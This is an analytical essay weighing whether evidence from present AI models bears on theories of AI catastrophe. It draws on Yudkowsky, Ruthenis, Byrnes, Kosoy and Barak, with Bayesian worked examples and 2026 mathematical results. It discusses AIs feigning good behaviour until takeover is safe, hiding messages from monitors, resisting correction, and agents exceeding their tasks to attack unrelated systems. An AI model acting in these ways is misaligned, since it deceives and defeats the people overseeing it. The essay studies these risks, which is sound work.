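Ngo brought up self-improvement in 2021 because he thought Yudkowsky had made a mistake about it and was now making the same mistake about *consequentialism*, which here means choosing actions for their consequences, as a planner does when it works out how to reach a goal. Both men thought that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. But Ngo argues in the notes titled *3rd discussion* that Yudkowsky twice focused on one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such things become in the real world. In Ngo's view, this led Yudkowsky each time to predict a dramatic jump from a little of the dangerous property to a lot of it, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

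Yudkowsky replied that messiness was the wrong diagnosis. He distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a right argument about the wrong subject. If the startup gets its million users and its servers crash, it had a wrong argument about the right subject and needs a better theory of servers. If it never manages to hire programmers, its theory of servers may have been excellent, but it should have asked what else could determine whether it succeeded. Yudkowsky said his own mistake about self-improvement was of the second kind. He thought people should learn very different lessons from the two kinds of error, while Ngo at first saw little more than a difference in wording.

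Ngo then found a better reply. Yudkowsky was using the theory to say what would happen, and for that he also had to assume that "nothing else will break this abstraction or render it much less relevant". Once this premise is included, a right argument about the wrong subject becomes simply a wrong argument. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo went on to make three claims:

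1. Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism lead to extinction only if a premise of this kind is true.
2. A surprising revolution in AI would make the premise harder to believe, even for someone who didn't know which revolution it would be.
3. If someone in 2008 had learned that such a revolution was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was important for understanding AGI and its risks.

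Yudkowsky answered that he had already allowed for surprises by saying that people should stay ready for a "miracle", an unexpected development that might save them. He put the chance of being saved this way below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. He also asked why anyone should expect the surprise to come in this particular place. He said it was reasonable to think that AI might go through another revolution before AGI, but that counting on one with particular benefits was like expecting to win the lottery after seeing the first ball.

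Ngo's argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the surprise comes from. The premise is that *nothing* else will get in the way, so a surprise from any direction could make it false. But Yudkowsky is right that when his forecast becomes less likely, some of the lost probability goes to outcomes that are no better. Deep learning was the kind of surprise Ngo describes, and it brought powerful AI sooner than Yudkowsky had expected without making it any easier to understand. Someone who learned in 2008 that deep learning was coming should have become less confident in the self-improvement story, but not necessarily less worried about AI.

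The effect on overall worry also depends on how many other arguments support the same conclusion. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky commented later in 2021 on an essay by Christiano and gave several reasons why steady technical progress might still have sudden effects. The first was that the Go-playing program AlphaGo added only a small amount of new technology to what already existed, yet broke the trend in Go ability. The second was that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. The third was self-improvement. Yudkowsky also complained that people tended to treat whichever scenario he described as the only support for his whole view.

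### Dividing the blame

Ngo's missing premise illustrates a problem that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. As with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, an experiment almost never tests a hypothesis alone. If a theory T and a bridging premise B together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur, we can infer that at least one of T and B is false, but not which one. Gershman (2019) describes an influential view, known as the Duhem–Quine thesis, that no rule can determine which to give up, because hypotheses are tested together, "as a corporate body", as the philosopher W. V. Quine put it. Gershman also notes that blaming an extra assumption can lead to discoveries, as it did with Neptune.

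A failed prediction about current models therefore doesn't by itself refute the theory, but the theory's supporters can't assume that it counts only against the bridging premise. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much less confident we should be in each.

Suppose a theory holds that any AI that pursues long-term goals will resist correction. Someone gives the theory a probability of 0.5 and gives 0.6 to the *present bridge*, the premise that today's models pursue long-term goals. They treat the two as independent. Researchers then test the models, which accept correction every time. This result has a probability of 0.1 if the theory and the present bridge are both true, and 0.5 otherwise.

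| Theory | Present bridge | Probability before | Probability of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| True | False | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| False | True | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| False | False | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The theory is true in the top two rows, so its probability is now 0.13/0.38, or about 0.34. The present bridge is true in the first and third rows, so its probability is now 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. The theory's probability has fallen by about a third and the bridge's by about a fifth.

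Uncertainty about the bridge weakens the evidence against the theory. If the person had been sure that today's models pursue long-term goals, the Bayes factor against the theory would have been 5, but it is a little under 2. However, if the theory is true, the chance that today's models pursue long-term goals is now only 0.03/0.13, or 23%. Anyone who still believes the theory should therefore think that these models probably don't pursue long-term goals, and can't comfortably use them as examples of AIs that do.

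Philosophers disagree about whether calculations like this solve Duhem's problem. The standard Bayesian treatment, which John Dorling introduced, puts every relevant probability into the sum. Michael Strevens objected, in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), that the standard solution begs the question against people who think that there is no solution. His alternative isolates the damage that a theory suffers purely from the discovery that it and its partner are not both true. When the two are independent and the result refutes the pair outright, the theory's new probability is

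P(T) × (1 − P(B)) / (1 − P(T) × P(B)).

With the numbers above, the probability of the theory would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, and that of the bridge from 0.6 to 0.43. Whichever was less probable beforehand loses a larger share of its probability.

The two methods give different answers when the result is not equally likely in the remaining cases. For example, if the theory is true but today's models have no long-term goals, they might be almost certain to accept correction. Raising the probability in the second row of the table from 0.5 to 0.9 to reflect this leaves the theory's probability at 0.46, only slightly lower than before the test. Dorling's method includes this effect in its answer, while Strevens's excludes it as a separate effect of the evidence. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two and prefers Dorling's. That seems right for someone who wants to know what to believe after a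 test, since it would be odd to leave out something they know. But it also lets supporters protect the theory by quietly raising the probability in the second row once they have seen the result.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that it doesn't tell scientists which hypothesis to blame, and that in practice they often find out by testing the extra assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) also argues, from a position closer to Popper's, that such assumptions can face tests of their own. Scientists can take this advice and still use Bayes' rule. Suppose that separate experiments, perhaps on whether models keep working towards a goal through long tasks and repeated obstacles, had already raised the probability of the present bridge from 0.6 to 0.95. The same good behaviour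 would then have lowered the probability of the theory from 0.5 to 0.19. If the experiments had instead lowered the bridge's probability to 0.1, the theory's would have fallen only to 0.48.

### Present and later bridges

A forecast of catastrophe depends on a *later bridge* rather than the present one. The later bridge is the premise that AIs will be of the kind the theory describes once they are powerful enough to escape human control. Suppose its probability before the test is also 0.6. The probability that the theory and the later bridge are both true is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 before the test.

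If the later bridge is independent of the present one, its probability stays at 0.6 after the models' good behaviour. The theory's probability has dropped to 0.34, so the probability of the combination falls from 0.30 to about 0.21. If the two bridges are the same premise, the combination is the top row of the table, and its probability falls to about 0.08. If there is an even chance that the bridges are the same premise, and otherwise they are independent, the result is about 0.14.

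"My theory was about something later" is a fair defence only to the extent that the two bridges are independent. Even if they are fully independent, anyone who thought today's models were fairly likely to be in the theory's scope has to lower their confidence in the theory itself. Someone could avoid nearly all of that loss only by having thought beforehand that today's models were probably outside its scope, but then they also give up most of the support that bad behaviour could have provided. If the models had resisted correction, confidence in the theory would have risen from 0.5 to 0.60 for someone who gave the present bridge a probability of 0.6, but only to 0.52 for someone who gave it 0.1.

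Whether the two bridges are independent depends on *why* the present one might be false. Today's models might lack long-term goals only because developers haven't yet trained them on tasks that take months. If developers plan to do that next, the later bridge could still be true. But perhaps this kind of training doesn't produce long-term goals, however long the tasks are. In that case, if later systems are trained the same way, both bridges will be false.

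Evidence from present-day AI bears more on some theories of AI catastrophe than on others. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about AI built with anything like current techniques, so findings about current systems are fairly relevant to it. They can still argue that a much more capable system will differ in some important way, but they need to explain why the difference matters. Byrnes expects powerful AI to be a different kind of system from language models, so he can give less weight to findings about current models.

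The self-improvement case falls between the extremes. Deep learning undermined the premise that AI would reach its present abilities by redesigning itself. The premise failed partly because researchers could make progress by adding computing power, without understanding intelligence very well. If that continues to work far beyond the human level, self-improvement may not be decisive later either, and the cost of hardware will limit what an AI can gain by rewriting its own code. The premise also failed because earlier systems were too weak to do AI research. That limitation is already disappearing, so the failure is much weaker evidence about what AI will do once it can carry out the research by itself.

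## The argument that present AI belongs to a different class

Defenders of a theory can set aside most present evidence if they have a good reason to think that today's models lack something later systems will have. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, offers such a reason in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). The post answers critics who had studied how language models work and concluded that the old fears about AI were mistaken. Ruthenis accepts much of what the critics say about language models, and argues roughly as follows:

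1. Theories of catastrophe are about systems that model the world and plan towards goals as humans do, but with far more power and different values. The only known systems of this general kind are humans and some human groups.
2. Language models do not secretly plan towards goals of their own, and their training cannot make them start.
3. An AI that cannot plan in this way cannot match humans' general ability either. The same limit keeps language models safe and keeps them from doing anything remarkable.
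4. Language models will therefore never make great discoveries, however large they get, and companies that want human-level AI will have to find a way past the limit.
5. When they find it, they will remove the cause of the safety as well.
6. The safety of language models therefore provides almost no evidence about the systems that the theories describe.

Premise 3 matters most because, without it, developers might add the missing ability and keep the safety. It also explains how Ruthenis and the critics can draw opposite conclusions from the fact that language models don't plot. The critics conclude that the theory of plotting AIs is probably wrong. Ruthenis concludes that language models are not general intelligences, because any general intelligence could plot. Both inferences are valid, so the choice between them depends on which claim is more doubtful: that general intelligence brings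 the ability to plot, or that language models are on the way to general intelligence.

Ruthenis also describes how the argument could matter in practice. An engineer correctly concludes that the current kind of AI is safe, and later makes a small change to fix a limitation in its design. The engineer still thinks of the system as a language model with a minor addition, and doesn't notice that the addition removed the property the conclusion depended on. This warning is sensible even if premise 3 is false, because a design change can invalidate a safety result in many ways.

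### Humans as the precedent

The support for premise 1 comes from human history. Cleverer people tend to be better at getting what they want and at deceiving others, and groups whose values differ only slightly have often tried to wipe each other out. Ruthenis expects an AI that is cleverer than us and has different values to behave the same way.

A commenter, probably Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, an account of how training shapes motives, replied that the same precedent supports a much milder conclusion. Humans tend not to destroy the world, and they tend to care about other humans. The commenter added that an analogy is informative only when a shared causal mechanism produces the outcome in both cases. A simple electrical circuit can simulate a weight on a spring because the equation for the circuit's charge, Lq″ + q/C = 0, has the same form as the equation for the weight's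 motion, mx″ + kx = 0. Nobody had identified a mechanism shared by humans and future AIs that would give an AI goals it pursues consistently across situations.

Ruthenis called the milder generalisation weaker, but relied more on the argument that, with extinction at stake, developers should have to show that their systems will *not* have humans' dangerous properties. That may be a good rule for deciding what to permit, but it doesn't change how probable an observation is under either theory, so it can't make the behaviour of language models uninformative. Ruthenis also said that the two sides had about the same amount of evidence, since each was generalising from a class of cases that might not apply. If so, a neutral reader should give some weight to each class, and discount the evidence from language models without discarding it.

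Turner still put the chance of a huge AI catastrophe at 5–15%, and expected the danger to come from the software that people build around models to make them act as agents.

### What would justify a choice of class

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference-class problem*. A reference class is the group of cases from which someone generalises to a new one, and every new case belongs to many such groups. The logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The share of fifty-year-old Englishmen who live to 61 differs from the share of people with tuberculosis who do. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. On his account, the probability of surviving *given* membership of a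 particular class can be clear, but the problem arises when someone asks for the probability of surviving without specifying a class.

Future AIs belong to the class of systems trained on human writing, most of which have been fairly harmless. They may also belong to the class of agents more capable than their neighbours, which has a much worse record. The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class with enough cases, but the class of superhuman AIs has no cases.

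In one exchange under the post, two people reached different conclusions by comparing present AI to different things. A commenter imagined that people feared an invasion by superintelligent aliens, and that scientists then captured an animal from the aliens' planet, as clever as a chimpanzee, and got it to summarise novels, follow instructions and try to be harmless. The commenter thought this should be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis replied with an analogy in which a tribe adopts a stray puppy from a nearby technological civilisation. The puppy grows up loyal, but its loyalty is no evidence about whether the civilisation plans to wipe out the tribe and take its land.

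The commenter replied that the tribe already understands human motives and so has little to learn from a dog, whereas nobody knows what will motivate future AIs. Language models also do valuable intellectual work, unlike puppies. Ruthenis then turned the city's inhabitants, and the puppy, into cyborgs that the tribe doesn't understand. The comparison now depended entirely on what the puppy and the city's rulers had in common, which neither story specified.

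In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, the philosopher Daniel Steel offers a way to judge whether one case is a good guide to another. Aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, we can trace how each species breaks down the poison and compare the steps where they are likely to differ. Humans are more like rats at the steps that matter. If we had to know everything about the human case before trusting the rat, we wouldn't need the rat. Steel's method is meant to avoid this circle by comparing only the steps where a difference is likely and would change the result, which takes much less knowledge.

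By this standard, two systems don't belong in one class just because both are "AI" or have "general intelligence". Anyone generalising from today's models has to say which part of their training or design produces the good behaviour, and why later systems will share it. An objector has to name a step at which later systems will differ, and explain why the difference would change their behaviour. Ruthenis names goal-directed planning, which present models lack, and premises 2 and 3 are claims about that step.

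### Planning in the open

Premise 2 was doubtful even in 2023. A long review posted under *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* points out that a language model learns to predict text, much of which records the decisions of people pursuing goals. A system that gets good at predicting those decisions might develop something like goal-directedness itself. The reviewer also complained that "language model" was too vague for the argument because it didn't specify which kinds of further training count.

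A commenter, probably the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, raised a more damaging objection. A *forward pass* is a single run through the network that produces the next small piece of text. A model might be unable to do any serious planning within one pass, but plan very well over many passes by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. People could then monitor the plans, as long as the model wrote them honestly and hid no messages in them. The commenter thought it unlikely that an AI able to automate research would be built this way, but gave it a probability of about 15%.

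Ruthenis replied that the idea of an AI that could automate all research but couldn't plan towards goals was incoherent. Greenblatt basically agreed, because the imagined system as a whole would plan, but in readable language. So premise 3 combines the claim that great ability requires planning, which both accepted, with the claim that it requires planning people can't see, which doesn't follow from the first. The theory of catastrophe depends on the second claim to explain why nobody would notice in time, so premise 3 is weaker on this point than it looks.

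The commenter who wrote about the captured alien animal objected to the sharp line between AGI and everything else. We can instead ask how much dangerous goal-pursuit each level of ability requires. The answer for language models could have been worse. People get animals to do things mostly by offering them something they want, and an AI might likewise have needed drives as strong as a chimpanzee's to be as useful as GPT-4. It might even have loved summarising novels so much that it manipulated its users into giving it more.

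This commenter also estimated that AI being able to greatly speed up science without dangerous planning was favoured by the evidence from language models by a factor of about 1.5 or 2. Someone who had thought this as likely to be true as false would now give it a probability of 60% to 67%. The commenter expected later models to justify larger updates as they became more like AGI, and asked those who had not yet started updating when they would.

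Greenblatt would have accepted a more modest conclusion, that the harmlessness of ordinary chatbots is not much evidence about far more powerful systems. But the claim of "nearly no data" also covers experiments designed to be informative, such as training a model to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. Ruthenis conceded that the title might be inaccurate and that a wish for a provocative headline might have played a part. Ruthenis also agreed that present training provides some data about how rewards and other pressures shape a system. The remaining claim was that the processes inside a language model may not include everything important in an AGI's thinking. This is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how much they do include.

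### The forecast about discoveries

Premise 4 is a forecast, so checking it tests the argument without relying on anyone's choice of analogy. Ruthenis wrote that language models and similar AIs would not do "anything really interesting", such as autonomously inventing new fields, making outstanding scientific discoveries or revolutionising technology.

In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a note in which Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, said that Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. In early August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, at a reported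 cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

At that point a sceptic could still argue that AI was not doing great mathematics. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted the results into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others applied known techniques to problems where experts had not used them. Claude had also tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. It failed, but the attempt led to a new result about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the conjecture. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist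 check it.

The pace then increased. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct, after confirming that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several independent checkers.

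Two common doubts about AI discoveries don't apply to the Riemann proof. People had singled out the problem long before it was solved, which answers the doubt that companies publish only their successes and their models may be solving problems that happen to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a post in which Yudkowsky called it the one result in mathematics that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof can also be verified by a proof checker, which answers the doubt that people read more into an AI's output than is there.

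But Claude had human guidance. By Alpöge's own account, also in Mowshowitz, he had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of which was itself new, and he guided the work to the real problem that most resembled that setting. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude's advances went beyond what he knew of some of the mathematics, and that no human yet fully understands the proof. So a person chose the goal and an important part of the approach, and the AI did much of the work that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years.

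It is also not yet clear how original the ideas are. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March, according to Understanding AI, that people prize problems like this one because solving them seems to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis contained many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it used something completely different.

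Outside mathematics, the pattern is similar but less dramatic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that people and AI reported security flaws in software at a sharply higher rate in 2026 than in 2025. Most of the extra reports credit AI for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, but only a small share do for Firefox and Microsoft's products. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number reported.

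Ruthenis's forecast has completely failed on any ordinary reading of "anything really interesting", but not on a strict reading, because no language model has invented a whole field by itself.

### The exception for modified models

In the comments, Ruthenis explained that the safe systems were literal language models "as trained today, but scaled up". A language model built into a larger program that let it plan and act might no longer count as a mere language model, so the claims about safety and limited ability might not apply. Ruthenis expected this approach to need too much computing power, but would not have been "totally flabbergasted" if some clever version of it worked.

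The systems of late 2026 arguably fall under this exception. Developers train them extensively by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The models also write out long chains of reasoning and use tools such as proof checkers. But if these changes take the systems out of the class of mere language models, premise 6 no longer covers them. The exception can therefore save the forecast only if the argument does not apply to the most capable AI that people can now study.

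Ruthenis also narrowed the exception later. In *A Bear Case*, published on 5 March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI, and explicitly included reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning. Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI models making discoveries by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, and complained that in one case from the time, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew to be easy and then picked the right answer from several that the AI proposed.

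In the same post, Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", but wrote that if it did, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might be invalid. Mathematics still has unsolved problems, but its most famous problem has been solved by a method that Ruthenis expected to stop well short of this. Anyone who found *A Bear Case* convincing should now be much less confident in it.

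### If the ability has arrived

Suppose Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows the kind of ability that premise 3 is about. If Claude also has the dangerous kind of planning, it belongs to the class that the theory describes, and its behaviour is relevant evidence, though its good behaviour could still be a pretence. If Claude doesn't plan in that way, premise 3 is false, and an AI can make major discoveries without the property that was supposed to make it dangerous. That removes one of the main reasons for expecting danger to come with ability.

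If premise 3 is true and Claude has the ability, Claude must be a dangerous planner. So someone who is sure that Claude has the ability can't consistently be more confident in premise 3 than they are that Claude is a dangerous planner. If they think there is a 10% chance that Claude is a dangerous planner, they can give premise 3 a probability of at most 10%.

A defender's best reply is to doubt that mathematics shows the relevant ability. If they are only 50% sure that it does, and treat this as independent of premise 3, they can give premise 3 a probability of up to 20%, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The doubt is reasonable because computers can check mathematical answers, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *A Bear Case*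 similarly predicted that the benefits of reinforcement learning would mostly stay within fields where answers are easy to check.

Yudkowsky draws nearly the same boundary but reaches a much more worrying conclusion. He wrote after the proof that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He and Ruthenis could therefore agree about what the Riemann proof shows and still disagree about whether AI research is more like proving theorems or planning a wedding. Parts of it, such as making a training program run faster, are easy to test. Judgments about which new lines of research are promising are much harder to test. An AI limited to the easily tested work might speed up research a great deal without taking it over.

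### A different way of learning

Byrnes argues for discounting evidence from present AI because later AI will acquire its motives differently, an argument that doesn't depend on language models being weak. Language models get most of their abilities and habits by imitating human writing. In two 2025 posts titled *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes argues that the AI to worry about will learn much more like a human brain. He expects that after a change of method, powerful AIs will work things out for themselves, guided by a reward signal, and that they will be ruthless unless someone designs that signal to give them something like human kindness.

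This account meets Steel's standard better than Ruthenis's does because it identifies imitation as the step at which present and future systems differ, and explains why the difference would affect behaviour. If language models are decent largely because they copy people who are mostly decent, a system that doesn't copy people lacks that source of decency, no matter how capable language models became before it.

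It also suggests which abilities to watch. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, another of Byrnes's posts, discusses *autonomous learning* and the human ability to tell whether ideas fit together and make sense. In mathematics, an external proof checker can do much of this judging, so success there is weaker evidence that an AI has the ability itself. A comment under *A Bear Case*, probably by Byrnes, predicted that language models would always struggle with large bodies of new, interconnected ideas that are not already on the internet. A 17-million-line proof that nobody had written before seems hard to reconcile with this prediction, even with a checker's help.

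Byrnes claims that language models will stall and be replaced by a different kind of AI, and that a system that learned without imitation would be dangerous. The discoveries make the first claim less likely but hardly affect the second. However, as language models do more AI research, it becomes more likely that the first AI to escape human control will be developed from them, or that they will help invent the method that replaces them. If they do help invent it, their trustworthiness would matter even if Byrnes is right about what comes next, because they would be doing some of the work of making their successors safe.

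How much to discount the evidence depends on how likely the method is to change. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a probability of 30% whether or not the method changes. Suppose also that a run of good behaviour is evidence against catastrophe with a Bayes factor of 2 if powerful AI descends from language models, but has no bearing if it doesn't. With a 90% chance of a new method, the 30% falls only to about 29%. With a 50% chance, it falls to about 24%. Byrnes can therefore reasonably leave his estimate almost unchanged, while someone who expects powerful AI to descend from language models should drop to about 18%.

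He has a second reason for concern, which researchers *can* test using present systems. In an online discussion of the posts, he said that even if imitation remains part of the process, he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on AIs' final behavior, and the human influence to shrink. Developers have already been moving in that direction. If he is right, models' motives should become less human-like as the share of reinforcement learning rises, and researchers can check by comparing versions of one model at different stages of training. Finding no such trend over large increases in reinforcement learning would be evidence against his second reason, but would barely affect his first, the change to a method without imitation.

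The reviewer of Ruthenis's 2023 post suggested drawing the line between situations instead of systems. On this view, the danger arises when an AI has a complicated goal, must act in conditions that nobody can simulate well beforehand, and is capable enough for its mistakes to be catastrophic. The reviewer thought that no AI of the time was in that situation, and that the theories that predict catastrophe also predicted roughly the good behaviour people were seeing. This view is compatible with language models becoming AGI, so their discoveries don't refute it. It implies that evidence from present AI should count for more as companies let agents act with less supervision on tasks where a mistake could do serious harm.

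## Whether safety learned on weak systems carries over to powerful ones

Even if language models do develop into the powerful AIs of the future, there is still a reason to discount their good behaviour today. No present AI could overpower humanity if it tried, so developers have never had to use their safety methods on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central difficulty in making AI safe. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate the time before AI could kill everyone or resist attempts to change it from the time after. Their argument goes roughly like this:

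1. Developers can safely test their methods only before that point, when people would survive a failure and could learn from it.
2. The methods have to work after it, when a failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.
3. The later AI will see that it has a real option of taking over. The earlier AI sees no such option.
4. Developers can't properly fake the option in a test. An AI that mistakes fake weapons for real ones is less capable than the AI they are worried about.
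5. To infer what the later AI will do, developers therefore need a theory of how an AI's mind works and how it changes as the AI gets smarter. They can't test that theory on the later AI in advance.
6. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people rely on them in a fundamentally new environment.
7. Getting this right on the first try would take an unusually good understanding of AI, and researchers have an unusually poor one.

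For step 3, they imagine someone who is considering making a coworker called Bob the dictator of their country, and who first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. The trial reveals little about how Bob would use real power, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up. As the country's dictator, he could order an army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different option from abusing his mock power in the town.

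Their example for step 6 is Newtonian mechanics. Suppose aliens had once offered Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light, and threatened to destroy Earth if the delivery failed. Newton's theory had made a huge number of correct predictions, and only a few small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, suggested that it would fail at such speeds. The example shows that a lot of evidence can mislead people about new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newton's theory also worked for spacecraft, which didn't exist when he devised it.

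### Why a new option might change behaviour

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, criticised the book in *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). One commenter accepted that conditions where mistakes are fatal differ from those where they aren't, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replied that the difference is obviously important here, because someone who could confidently take over has an incentive to betray people that someone who couldn't mostly lacks.

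That incentive matters only if the AI wants something it could get by taking over. An AI that cares about following instructions as an end in itself could see the option and ignore it. The argument therefore depends on there being a reason to think that an AI that behaves well while weak would behave differently once powerful. One possible reason is that it was deliberately behaving well until it was safe to stop, but there are others.

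One reason safety may not carry over is that a more powerful AI has options that never came up in training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Plausibly Be Fine*, which is more hopeful overall, gives the example of an AI replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Developers could not have rewarded an AI for refusing to do this, because no AI in training could do it. A model with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might have behaved well until then without any deception.

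Another commenter on Barak's post described a case in which the safety methods carry over perfectly and people die anyway. A weak AI has aims that differ slightly from humanity's, and it does many vaguely helpful things in pursuing them. A later AI's aims differ by the same small amount, but it can take over and satisfy them better by getting rid of humans. This case assumes that the AI pursues its aims without limit, which Carlsmith's safe assistant, for example, would not do.

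### The three conditions and the agents of 2026

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, probably wrote the review of *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that tied the danger to particular situations. She gave a reason for each of her three conditions. The goal has to be complex, because a complex goal is hard to specify and an AI may extend it wrongly to new cases. The AI has to make decisions that developers can't rehearse in a simulation and that allow catastrophic mistakes, because developers could add harmless mistakes to the training data. Finally, the ability needed to do the job has to be enough to cause a catastrophe, because otherwise an AI could be useful while still too weak to cause one.

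Kosoy wrote that no modern AI system was in this situation. She considered this the most basic reason why the relative ease of aligning modern systems is little reassurance. She also thought someone would eventually have to put an AI in it, if only to defend against dangerous AIs built by irresponsible people.

Today's agents meet the first condition. People expect an agent to finish its task without breaking anything, exceeding its authority or harming outsiders, and nobody can write down everything this involves. Agents also meet half of the second condition, because they act on live computer systems that no simulation fully reproduces. For example, NDTV Profit reported that agents went beyond their tasks and launched cyber activity against unrelated targets. But people survived that mistake and could train later models to avoid it, so it was not catastrophic in Kosoy's sense.

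The third condition is the main one still missing. Sienicki and Sienicki wrote in October 2026 that many scenarios for AI destroying humanity depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Their conditions for an AI to do this by itself include autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards, which companies can supply without making the AI smarter. Kosoy's claim still holds if "catastrophic" means that humanity could not recover, but if it only means very serious damage, the claim is doubtful for agents that can attack strangers' computers.

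Her argument is therefore a weaker reason to set aside evidence from current systems than it was in 2023. How agents handle complex goals in unfamiliar conditions is now evidence about two of the difficulties she described, but still not about how they would act if they could defeat everyone.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be a long middle period in which people can still correct an AI's faults. They compare this to genetically engineering humans to be smarter over many generations. The final generation could easily defeat everyone else, but people would get more than "one try" at making the process safe because they could watch the generations in between.

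Yudkowsky and Soares had used a less reassuring comparison, to people who enslave young dragons. It hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because they will roast their owners once they mature. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. But the same objection applies to the comparison with generations of genetically enhanced humans, since nobody has bred those either.

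Their better evidence is the history of OpenAI's models. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, the models became much more controllable and better at following instructions. Barnett and colleagues credit this to OpenAI releasing models, observing problems and patching them, rather than to any single breakthrough in alignment. This shows that correction can keep up with large increases in ability. But part of the improvement came from greater competence, since GPT-1 was too weak to follow most instructions. OpenAI could also see and survive each failure.

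Barak argues for gradual correction by extending the comparison with Bob, who starts as an intern, becomes a junior employee and then a manager of other Bobs, and later runs a real town, then a province and perhaps a country. Each Bob is more capable than the last and has more real power. People would get no warning only if every Bob seemed perfectly helpful until the day someone made the Bobs dictators of the world, by design or by accident. Barak finds this very unlikely because AIs are not perfect at anything else. He doesn't think safety will come by default, though, and says humanity could have many chances and miss them all.

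He expects that if AI is heading for catastrophe, the harm it causes will grow roughly exponentially over the years beforehand. For someone who shares this view, a long period in which AIs gained authority but did no more harm than before would be strong evidence against catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a period could come just before a catastrophe, so for them it would be much weaker evidence.

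Lawfare's review of the book says Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including what happens between now and the first superhuman AI. The answer could matter a lot even to people who take the danger seriously. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, estimated that three years of working with near-human AIs before they became obviously superintelligent would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This is a guess, but a threefold reduction would lower a 30% risk to 10%.

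### The last step is still a first time

In the top comment under Barak's post, Yudkowsky (apparently) replies that gradual progress does not remove the need to generalise. However small the steps, at some point people go from being able to learn from their failures to being killed by them. As another commenter put it, "you can only lose once in a repeated game". Aligning one year's model gives developers experience, but it doesn't protect them from getting the next one wrong.

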